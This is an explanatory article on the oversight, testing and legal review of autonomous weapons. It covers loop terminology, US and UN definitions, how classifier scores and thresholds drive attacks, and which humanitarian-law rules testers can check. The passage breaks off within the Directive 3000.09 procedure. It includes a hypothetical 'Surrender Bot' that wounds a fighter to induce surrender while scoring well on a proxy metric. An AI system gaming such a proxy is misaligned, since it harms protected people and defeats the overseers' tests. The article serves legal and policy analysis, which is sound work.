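# Oversight and auditing of autonomous weapons that attack without human approval of each target

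## What does it mean for a weapon to attack without a human approving each target?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Examples include some armed drones, guns that protect warships against incoming missiles, and munitions that home in on enemy radars. Armed forces want such weapons because they can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator.

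These weapons are also harder to oversee. A person who approves each target can reject a mistaken one. Without that person, the states that buy the weapon and the bodies that test and audit it have to establish beforehand whether it will attack only lawful targets, and how often it will make a false engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful target.

### One attack, stage by stage

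Military engineers call the steps that lead to a strike the "kill chain". *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023), an article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, describes a chain that starts with detecting a target, continues with deciding whether to engage it and with which weapon, and ends with carrying out the attack. An interruption at any stage can break the chain.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find mobile rocket launchers in farmland. During the search, its camera scans fields and roads and detects objects that might be launchers. At the identification stage, each object is classified as a launcher, a lorry or a tractor. At the selection stage, one of the objects identified as launchers becomes the target. The drone then attacks it. During damage assessment, a person or a sensor checks what the warhead hit and whether the launcher still works.

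The commander decided before take-off that rocket launchers are a proper kind of target. But as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out, that decision doesn't establish whether the particular object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. That question comes up only when the drone is already over the object, and a person or a machine has to answer it then.

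With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Writers often use "out of the loop" when nobody takes part after activation.

| Stage | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Nobody after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drone searches; operator may steer it | Drone searches; operator watches | Drone searches |
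| Identification | Software suggests a label; operator checks it | Software labels the object; operator can look if there is time | Software labels the object |
| Selection | Operator approves the target | Software picks the target; operator can overrule it | Software picks the target |
| Attack | Begins only after approval | Begins unless the operator stops it | Begins when the programmed conditions hold |
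| Damage assessment | Operator or analyst studies the footage | Operator or analyst studies the footage | People learn the result only if some sensor sends or stores data |

A weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks unless the operator stops it, rather than waiting for approval as it would with a human "in the loop". How well the operator can supervise it therefore depends on the time and information available. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives the examples of an automatic sentry gun, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome. People may be able to switch all three off, but they monitor and react far more slowly than the machine, so the entry treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as a matter of degree. An auditor told that an operator can stop a weapon would want to know how many seconds the operator has to do so and what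 the screen shows in that time.

A decision-support system may run the same image-recognition software as an autonomous drone, but it only proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to attack.

### How the United States and the UN experts define it

The most widely used definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still search for, track and identify targets, choose when to fire and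 steer itself to the target. Some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these categories to the loop terms. Human in the loop corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous, and human on the loop is closest to operator-supervised. *Warfare*, however, applies "semi-autonomous" to weapons with a human on the loop, which the Pentagon would class as autonomous. A claim that a weapon is "only semi-autonomous" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

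Another reason the match is rough, and a more important one for oversight, is that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a whole class such as one model of tank. The weapon can choose targets within the formation, so a human doesn't have to approve each tank. Just Security considers a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the definition whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The definition may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

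On 4 September 2026, the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its own characterisation of these systems, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The characterisation covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by a human operating the system. The text is not binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* noted. In November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

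Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. The chair also distinguished between a group and a class of targets, much as the Pentagon does. If people name only a category of target and the system decides which objects within it to attack, he said, the characterisation still applies. The source for his remarks is an unofficial automatic transcript on a United Nations site.

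Two criticisms affect what an auditor would have to examine. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of parts, but the final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari observes that in a network one sensor may detect the object, another node may confirm it and a third may fire, and that these roles can change from one engagement to the next. The parts that make up "the weapon" may then not be known in advance, and a test of the drone alone could miss an error that starts in another party's radar. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the lethality wording far too broad, because a system that attacks only equipment can still kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area.

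### An old capability, and a choice about how to use it

A weapon doesn't need machine learning to attack without a human approving each target. The Israeli Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Radars reveal their position by transmitting, so a weapon can find them with a receiver and fixed rules about which signals to pursue. Lundgren and Wood note that the common definition of autonomous weapons covers decades-old anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors, and even landmines, which can be purely mechanical, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. An audit limited to "AI weapons" would therefore miss many of the autonomous weapons that armed forces already own.

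Whether a human approves each target can depend on how people choose to operate a weapon, as the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the US company Anduril show. According to Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final call on each potential target the drone finds. The same drone would be operator-supervised under the marketing description and semi-autonomous under the chief executive's. These are the manufacturer's own descriptions, reported second-hand. They are enough to show that both arrangements are possible, but not which one a given unit uses at a given time.

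The American and UN texts may also classify this drone differently. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. The chair reads the UN paragraph as covering weapons based on what they can do, so an Altius that could attack by itself would seem to be covered even while an operator approves every target.

American doctrine may be moving towards less human approval. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026, in an article that NDTV republished, that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to a human on the loop. The doctrine says the speed of war "may require the joint force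 to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine because the statement concerns the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the statement covers only AI, and a ship's gun that selects incoming missiles by fixed rules can be autonomous without AI. Outsiders also cannot compare the statement with the doctrine itself, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

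### From an image to a score, and from a score to an attack

When a weapon uses machine learning to recognise targets, it usually identifies them with a classifier, a program that assigns each object to one of several classes. Similar technology, trained on different data, helps self-driving cars recognise pedestrians. The program receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights. Developers show the network many labelled pictures, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's answers match the labels more often. They don't write rules such as "a launcher has tubes on its back".

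For each new object the network produces one raw number per class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Here *z*ₖ is the raw number for class *k*, and *n* is the number of classes. If a network with only three classes gives 3 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

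The score of 0.84 can be read as an 84% chance that the object is a launcher only if somebody has checked many such scores against ground truth, meaning what the objects really were, established independently of the weapon's own classification. The formula also divides the whole score among the classes it has. An ice-cream van belongs to none of the three, but its scores will still add up to 1, and the launcher class may receive most of that total.

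People also set a threshold, the lowest score at which the system treats an object as a target. At a threshold of 0.8, the system treats the object above as a launcher, but at 0.9 the drone flies on, even though the picture and the network are the same.

An invented example shows how the choice of threshold affects errors. The drone passes over 1,000 objects, 20 of which are launchers. At a low threshold, it finds 18 of the launchers but also wrongly classes 49 of the 980 other objects as launchers. Its false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly classes as targets, is 5%. Its precision, the share of objects classed as targets that are targets, is about 27% (18 out of 67). At a higher threshold, it finds 12 launchers and wrongly classes 5 other objects as launchers. The false alarm rate falls to about 0.5% and precision rises to 71%, but it misses eight launchers.

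A threshold high enough to rule out every mistake would stop the drone from attacking anything. The Department of Defense accepts this in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never engaging. People decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and setting the threshold is one way they build that decision into the weapon.

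When a human must approve each target, the system shows an operator any object that scores above the threshold and attacks only if the operator approves. A system that doesn't need this approval can attack based on the score, usually only if other conditions are also met, such as the object being inside a permitted area.

### What people still decide

Even when no human approves each target, people still make many decisions before and after the attack. Designers choose the sensors, the threshold and how the weapon behaves when something goes wrong. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to either break off or get further input from an operator. Developers choose which vehicles appear in the training data, in what weather and from what angles, and who labels them. Officials then approve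 the weapon for use, which in the United States sometimes requires a special review by senior officials first.

Before each mission, commanders set mission limits on the weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks. The UN experts' 2025 draft listed the same four limits. Someone then activates the weapon when they know, or should know, who else may be in the area. After the attack, people review what happened.

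An auditor can examine all of these decisions, because each can leave a record, such as a design file, a data set, a test report, a signed approval, a mission order or a log. Most of these records concern kinds of objects and situations rather than individual targets. The officer who activated the drone may have known the farmland well and set tight limits without ever seeing the vehicle it struck. The classifier's output may be the only assessment of that vehicle made at the time. If the drone stored the label and score but no picture, a reviewer would need another source to find out what the vehicle was.

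## What makes a targeting decision lawful, and how much of that can be tested?

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits which people and objects an attacker may strike. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. These rules are based on the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction (articles 48 and 50 to 52) means that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that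 person as one. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Article 41 also protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, are in the enemy's power or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. This protection lasts as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

The proportionality rule (articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions (article 57) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes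 clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

Several states that matter for autonomous weapons have not joined Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Customary law contains many of the same rules and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites a customary rule beside almost every treaty article it relies on.

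How much of a targeting decision's lawfulness a tester can check depends on the weapon and where it is used. One munition might circle over the open sea and dive on any ship whose radar transmits the signals of a particular enemy naval radar. A small armed drone might use a camera to search a town for enemy fighters. Nobody approves the individual targets of either. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more.

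### From a legal rule to a test requirement

In 2019 Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel working at the Naval War College, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* that an AI weapon's ability to follow a legal rule depends partly on whether people can express the weapon's goal in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, provided that the weapon can tell who is a civilian. For a goal like "Do the right thing", designers can only substitute numerical proxies.

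The table applies that idea to each rule.

| Rule | What a test can measure | What it can measure only through a proxy | What remains a commander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction between objects | How often the weapon recognises a tank or a type of radar, and how often it mistakes something else for one | Whether a lorry is serving the enemy, judged from its route or load | Whether destroying the object now offers a definite military advantage |
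| Distinction between people | How often it detects a person or a rifle | Whether someone is a fighter, judged from weapons, clothing or movement | Whether a civilian's conduct amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Surrender and wounds | How often it holds fire when actors perform set gestures | Intention to surrender, or inability to fight | What an ambiguous act means in its setting |
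| Doubt | How often objects with a given score turn out to be targets | Legal doubt, represented by a score threshold | Whether all the information together justifies an attack |
| Proportionality | Where the warhead lands and how far its fragments fly | Expected civilian casualties, estimated from a count of people nearby | The value of the military advantage, and what would be excessive |
| Precautions | How quickly and how often the weapon obeys an order to stop | Quality of verification, judged from image detail or agreement between sensors | What is feasible, and whether another weapon would cause less harm |

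A weapon can satisfy a proxy and still violate the standard the proxy stands for. Schuller imagines a "Surrender Bot" that enters enemy-held buildings first, armed with a laser, and learns which uses of the laser make defenders surrender. It is very successful, but it also learns to wound a fighter and leave him screaming so that the others give up. This may break a separate rule against causing unnecessary suffering, yet the robot would still score highly on a test that counted only surrenders.

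Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outline a hypothetical targeting system designed around the law from the start. They set out the legal tests it would have to apply and the variables it would need. The list is useful to testers even if nobody builds the system, because they can ask which sensor or person would supply the value of each variable.

### Recognising a lawful target

The munition over the sea comes under partly different law. Additional Protocol I's rules on attacks apply to sea warfare only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For attacks on ships, lawyers turn to the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*. Legal and naval experts prepared it between 1988 and 1994. The manual is not binding, as the ICRC notes, but its drafters thought that most of it states existing law.

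Under the manual, enemy warships are military objectives. Merchant ships are civilian objects unless they do something that makes them military objectives, such as carrying troops or gathering intelligence for the enemy. Hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats and several other classes are exempt from attack. For the anti-radar munition, distinction therefore comes close to the factual question of whether the signal comes from an enemy warship. Engineers can expose the receiver to thousands of recorded signals from naval radars and merchant ships' navigation radars, and count the mistakes. They would also have to check whether a neutral navy uses the same radar, because the signal alone would not reveal the ship's nationality. Commanders would need other intelligence, or a tightly drawn area, to rule out a neutral warship.

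Schuller's main example, an unmanned submarine, is similar. It combines intercepted signals, sounds and the movements of an underwater object into a percentage of certainty that the object is an enemy submarine, and attacks if that percentage is above a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules stop the attack if, for instance, the enemy submarine is in harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. Few civilians travel underwater, so he considers distinction much easier there than on land.

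According to the ICRC, tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", and their status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. But a lorry that takes soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, and a weapon that searches for such lorries could easily attack similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

In the town, the drone has to classify people, whose legal status depends on what they do and sometimes on why they do it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants to sell them for his own profit. If he is taking them to help the enemy, which could look identical on camera, he is directly participating in hostilities and loses his protection for as long as he does so.

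This problem affects the test data as well as the drone. To measure false engagements, someone must first record what each person in the test footage really was. Anyone can label a rifle from the picture, but labelling "direct participation in hostilities" requires evidence about purpose that the footage may not contain. Two competent lawyers could label the same clip differently, and the test would then measure agreement with one lawyer's opinion.

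Schuller and the ICRC disagree about whether better technology could overcome this difficulty. Schuller treats distinction as a yes-or-no question even in a city, but one that clutter and ambiguous human behaviour made too hard for the technology of 2019. The ICRC holds that nobody can reduce these assessments to numerical values in a target profile. Schuller's view seems right for membership of an army, which better evidence can establish. The ICRC's objection is more convincing for civilians who may be joining in the fighting, because better cameras do not show their motives.

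### Surrender and wounds

States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Sensor data from a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises his hands may look much like data from a soldier who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A wounded person may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

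Testers can stage some surrenders and injuries on a range. Actors could drop rifles, raise their hands, lie down or limp, in daylight and in smoke, while testers count how often the drone holds fire. Because a person's status can change within seconds, some actors should surrender after the drone has selected them and begun its dive. A drone that checks for surrender only when selecting a target would fail this test. But passing with fifty staged gestures would show only that the drone recognises those gestures, and the law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, by whatever means.

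Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. This makes it difficult for a manufacturer to argue that a drone never breaks the rule because it cannot recognise surrender. The ICRC adds that using such weapons against people, especially in swarms, could amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

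The anti-radar munition has the same weakness, although it matters less often. The San Remo manual exempts surrendered ships, lifeboats and life rafts from attack. A receiver tuned to radar signals cannot detect surrender, lifeboats or life rafts, and a surrendered warship may still have its radar on. The commander can reduce this risk only by using other information about the battle or by keeping the munition's period of operation short.

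### Why a confidence score is not legal doubt

Programming a drone to attack only when its score for "fighter" is above 0.95 does not implement the presumption of civilian status. The score measures how well a picture fits a label, whereas legal doubt is about whether a person or object is a lawful target, considering everything the attacker has reason to know. A classifier may give a vehicle 0.99 for "lorry" when it is entirely unclear what the lorry is being used for. And if a patrol reports by radio that a school is being evacuated along the same road, a commander's doubt should rise, but the score will not change.

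Even a score that testers have checked against ground truth can be misleading in a new place. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of targets and wrongly selects 1% of non-targets. Where half of all objects are targets, its precision (the share of its selections that are targets) is about 99%. In a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, its precision falls to about 48%, even though both rates are the same as in the test.

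The protocol also gives no percentage at which doubt begins. The ICRC describes the task as assessing whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack" in the particular situation. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a legal decision, so a test report should show who chose it, for which environment, and what precision it gave there.

The rule on doubt is narrower at sea. The San Remo manual's express presumption covers only vessels and aircraft in the exempt classes, such as a hospital ship that the enemy may be misusing. An ordinary cargo ship falls outside that presumption, but it is still civilian until its use makes it a military objective, and the attacker must do everything feasible to limit the attack to military objectives.

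### Why proportionality has no agreed scale

Most officers would agree, Schuller writes, that nobody would bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and that an army refusing every attack that might kill a civilian would lose the war. On cases between these extremes, he writes, people end up agreeing to disagree. States have had little reason to draw a clear line because they left the decision to commanders and rarely second-guessed it.

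The comparison is difficult partly because its two sides have no common unit. Engineers can measure blast and fragments, and analysts can estimate how many civilians are within range. They cannot count military advantage in the same way, and it changes. Destroying a bridge may matter greatly while enemy troops are approaching it and hardly at all a day later. The ICRC also includes indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, such as the effects of damaging a city's critical infrastructure.

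A designer could give the drone a fixed rule, such as aborting if it detects more than two other people within 30 metres of the target. Testers can measure how reliably it counts people, including how often it misses those indoors, but they can't establish that two is the right limit. That limit might be defensible for an attack on a senior commander and far too high for a lone sentry, so a person would have to choose it for each operation. In a crowded town the right limit may often be zero, and the drone would then rarely attack.

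Proportionality is usually simpler on the open sea. The crew of an enemy warship are combatants and don't count as incidental civilian harm. The main concern is the risk to other vessels nearby, which the commander can reduce by choosing an area away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. If the warship is in port, civilians on land are at risk and the protocol's rules on attacks apply.

### What precautions add

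Some precautions are easy to turn into engineering requirements. Testers can measure how quickly a drone obeys an order to stop, and how often it obeys when the enemy is jamming its radio. They can also check whether a munition disarms itself when its mission time runs out. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon either to let its user monitor the situation and intervene in time, or to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup. A munition far out at sea would probably depend on the second option.

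But in the ICRC's view, such features do not fulfil the duty by themselves, and choosing an autonomous weapon never excuses an attacker from precautions that were otherwise feasible. If a drone with a human in the loop could carry out the attack in the town, and its video link works, the law may require the commander to use that drone. The test programme should therefore compare the autonomous weapon with the other weapons the unit could use, because the commander could not make that choice properly from a report on the autonomous drone alone.

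### Can a known error rate be lawful?

Since no usable threshold rules out every mistake, a test report may give the commander an estimate of how many to expect. One argument for a legal limit on that number runs as follows:

1. The law judges attackers by what they reasonably believed on the information available at the time.
2. A measured error rate is part of the information available when the commander activates the weapon.
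3. A commander who knows the rate can therefore foresee roughly how many false engagements to expect.
4. Beyond some level, expected false engagements make the activation indiscriminate or disproportionate.

So some error rates make activation unlawful, even if the commander hopes that this particular mission will go well.

There is wide support for judging a targeting decision by the information available when it was made. The protocol refers to harm that an attacker may *expect* and to precautions that are *feasible*. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) call for commanders to assess in good faith the information available to them at the time, and the ICRC likewise refers to information from all sources reasonably available.

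There is also agreement that test results are part of that information. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) states that realistic testing can give commanders a reasonable expectation of a weapon's likely effects. The ICRC requires users to understand the risk of error and malfunction. It also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, so leaving the test report unread would not help a commander.

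The final premise is more open to dispute, because lawyers could classify a foreseen error in two ways. They could treat it like a bomb that goes astray and weigh it as incidental harm under proportionality, so that a very important target would justify a worse error rate. Or they could say that a weapon which often picks the wrong target cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and article 51 forbids attacks with such a weapon regardless of the military gain. The protocol sets no numerical limit for either rule. The stricter reading fits the facts better, because in a false engagement the weapon aims at the civilian rather than missing a soldier. A cautious commander would have to satisfy both rules.

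A fair reading of the ICRC's position is that using a weapon with a false-engagement rate above zero can be lawful if the user should not expect a false engagement in the circumstances. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, which taken literally would rule out every weapon that ever errs. But it also refers to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and to a user who can be "reasonably satisfied". The munition over an empty sea might meet this standard, but the drone from the earlier calculation clearly would not, because about half of the people it selects are not fighters.

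A low error rate cannot by itself make an attack lawful. A commander who learns that a wedding is taking place in the search area cannot rely on the weapon's low average error rate. For complex swarms that use machine learning, people can predict behaviour only as a distribution of probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a swarm well enough, and concludes that the swarm would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

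How well an autonomous weapon must perform is disputed. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), reports a widespread argument that such weapons must at least match a competent and conscientious soldier. Schuller would set the standard higher, somewhere between human performance and perfection. A 2018 post on an ICRC blog asks whether the law entitles victims to the best protection possible or the best that is "humanly possible". The duty to take precautions favours the more demanding answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers on foot misidentify 5% of the people they engage, a drone acting alone 2%, and soldiers who approve each target on the drone's video 1%. The drone outperforms the soldiers on foot, but its 2% error rate is hard to defend if approval over video is feasible. In a real comparison, testers would have to measure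 people under the same conditions as the machine, and each measured rate would have a margin of uncertainty.

### One attack or a hundred?

When a weapon can strike many times, it is unclear whether the "attack" is the whole operation from activation onwards or each separate strike. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but it treats every engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so. It also points to the treaty rules on landmines, which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

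Whether lawyers assess each strike or the whole mission affects how an error rate looks. If each strike has a 2% chance of being a false engagement and the errors are independent, the commander should expect about two false engagements over 100 strikes, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. Lawyers who looked at each strike alone might find every one acceptable, even though the commander would know at activation that the mission would probably include at least one false engagement.

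Looking only at the whole mission can also hide risk. If 90 of the strikes take place over empty fields with an error rate of 1%, and ten near a village with an error rate of 11%, the average is still 2%. That average hides the higher error rate near the village, where the strikes might well be unlawful if judged separately. A test report therefore has to give the error rate and the expected number of strikes for each kind of setting.

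For proportionality, Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that military advantage must be assessed from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this if the attack is a finite event with defined limits and unrelated strikes are assessed separately. An armed force that sends loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system may therefore consider what each strike contributes to the wider attack. This approach would be much harder to justify for a drone that patrols a town for a week, attacking whichever fighters it finds.

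### Could machines comply?

Some scholars think machines could follow these rules, perhaps better than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might one day behave more lawfully than soldiers, since they feel neither fear nor anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, and that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants may be lawful where there are no civilians. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) argues that weapons that learn may comply with the rules better without prior human approval.

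Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, holds instead that such weapons could not reliably apply distinction and proportionality. One argument collected in ESIL's essay is that matching a conscientious soldier would first require solving many deep research problems in AI and robotics.

Schmitt's argument is strong for the munition over the sea but weak for the drone in the town. Arkin predicts how well autonomous weapons will perform, so tests could support his argument where people agree on the right answer, as they do about what counts as a tank. People often disagree about whether someone is surrendering or directly participating in hostilities, so it would be unclear what it meant for a weapon to score better than a soldier on those judgments.

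The US government is closer to Schmitt. In its 2020 commentaries, it accepts that a weapon is unlawful if autonomy makes it inherently indiscriminate, but adds that autonomy can strengthen compliance when it reduces the likelihood of civilian harm. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), an American statement to the UN experts, claims that past advances in autonomy have made weapons more precise. Precision here means hitting the chosen target, and a precise weapon can still select the wrong one. The US also denies that existing law requires human control. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

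The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to military objectives by nature. Under these rules, the drone in the town would be illegal, but the anti-radar munition could remain in use within strict limits. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC complained that the UN experts' latest draft contained no such ban and had dropped the restriction on objects that was in the December 2025 version.

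That draft did require testing in realistic and varied conditions, and target identification and selection that are "adequately" predictable and reliable. The United States said in 2017 that the law of war does not require rigorous testing as such, though it may be useful. States that accept the draft's wording would still have to decide what error rate is adequate for a particular weapon in a particular place.

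## Who reviews an autonomous weapon before it is used?

The state that wants the weapon normally reviews it. Before the weapon is used, government lawyers check whether the state's forces can use it lawfully. This check is called a weapon review, and engineers and test units supply the evidence for it. In some countries, senior officials must also approve the weapon before troops receive it. No international body licenses weapons, and states have no general duty to show their test results to anyone else.

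### The duty in article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of the weapon, so a ministry that waits until delivery to consult its lawyers has started too late. Lawyers generally read "new" as new to the state, so a country buying a drone that another army has flown for years must still review it. The article also covers new methods of warfare, and a navy that lets an old missile choose its own targets for the first time has probably adopted one.

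The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

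The review of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on its expected use. A munition that dives on naval radars might pass for use in the open ocean but fail for a busy strait, and reviewers can approve it on the condition that it is not used in the strait. With most weapons, reviewers can leave the soldier who fires to decide whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target. When no soldier will approve the target, they have to ask how the weapon will distinguish lawful targets from other vehicles and how often it will make mistakes.

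More than 170 states are parties to the protocol and therefore bound by article 36. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons, because a state that doesn't know what its weapons do cannot make sure it uses them lawfully. States have not clearly accepted this as a legal duty.

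Few states are known to comply with Article 36. By most counts, about twenty or fewer have a standing review procedure, though others may review weapons case by case without saying so. The article doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and governments have a reason to keep the results secret, since a good review describes the conditions in which the weapon fails. Because of this secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether a review was thorough or a formality.

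### What the lawyer needs from the testers

A lawyer reviewing a new rifle cartridge can rely on a report about the wounds it causes, and the next million cartridges will behave much like the ones in the report. No comparable document exists for a drone that picks its own targets. Its design files show how it was meant to work, but only trials show which objects it attacks. To apply the legal tests, the lawyer would need at least:

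- the target types, places, weather and enemy deceptions that the armed forces expect the drone to meet
- how often it selected non-targets in each of these settings, and the margin of uncertainty on each figure
- what it does when a sensor fails or the enemy jams its radio
- how long an operator has to stop an attack, and how often operators managed it in trials
- the exact version that the testers used, including the sensor, the software, the network's weights and the score threshold

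The lawyer has to raise legal questions before the trials begin. If nobody asks the test unit to include actors who surrender, or lorries full of civilians, the report won't cover them, and repeating a range trial is expensive. The lawyer also depends on the testers to explain the results, because "96% correct" may sound reassuring to someone who doesn't know that most of the test pictures showed tanks in an empty desert.

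### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The United States has published the most detailed procedure, in Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

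The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, mines and anything that isn't a weapon system. A decision-support system seems to fall under the last exclusion.

**Sorting.** Officials first decide whether the weapon needs approval at the top of the department. Four kinds do not:

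- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships by attacking objects rather than people, when an attack comes too fast or in too great a number
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

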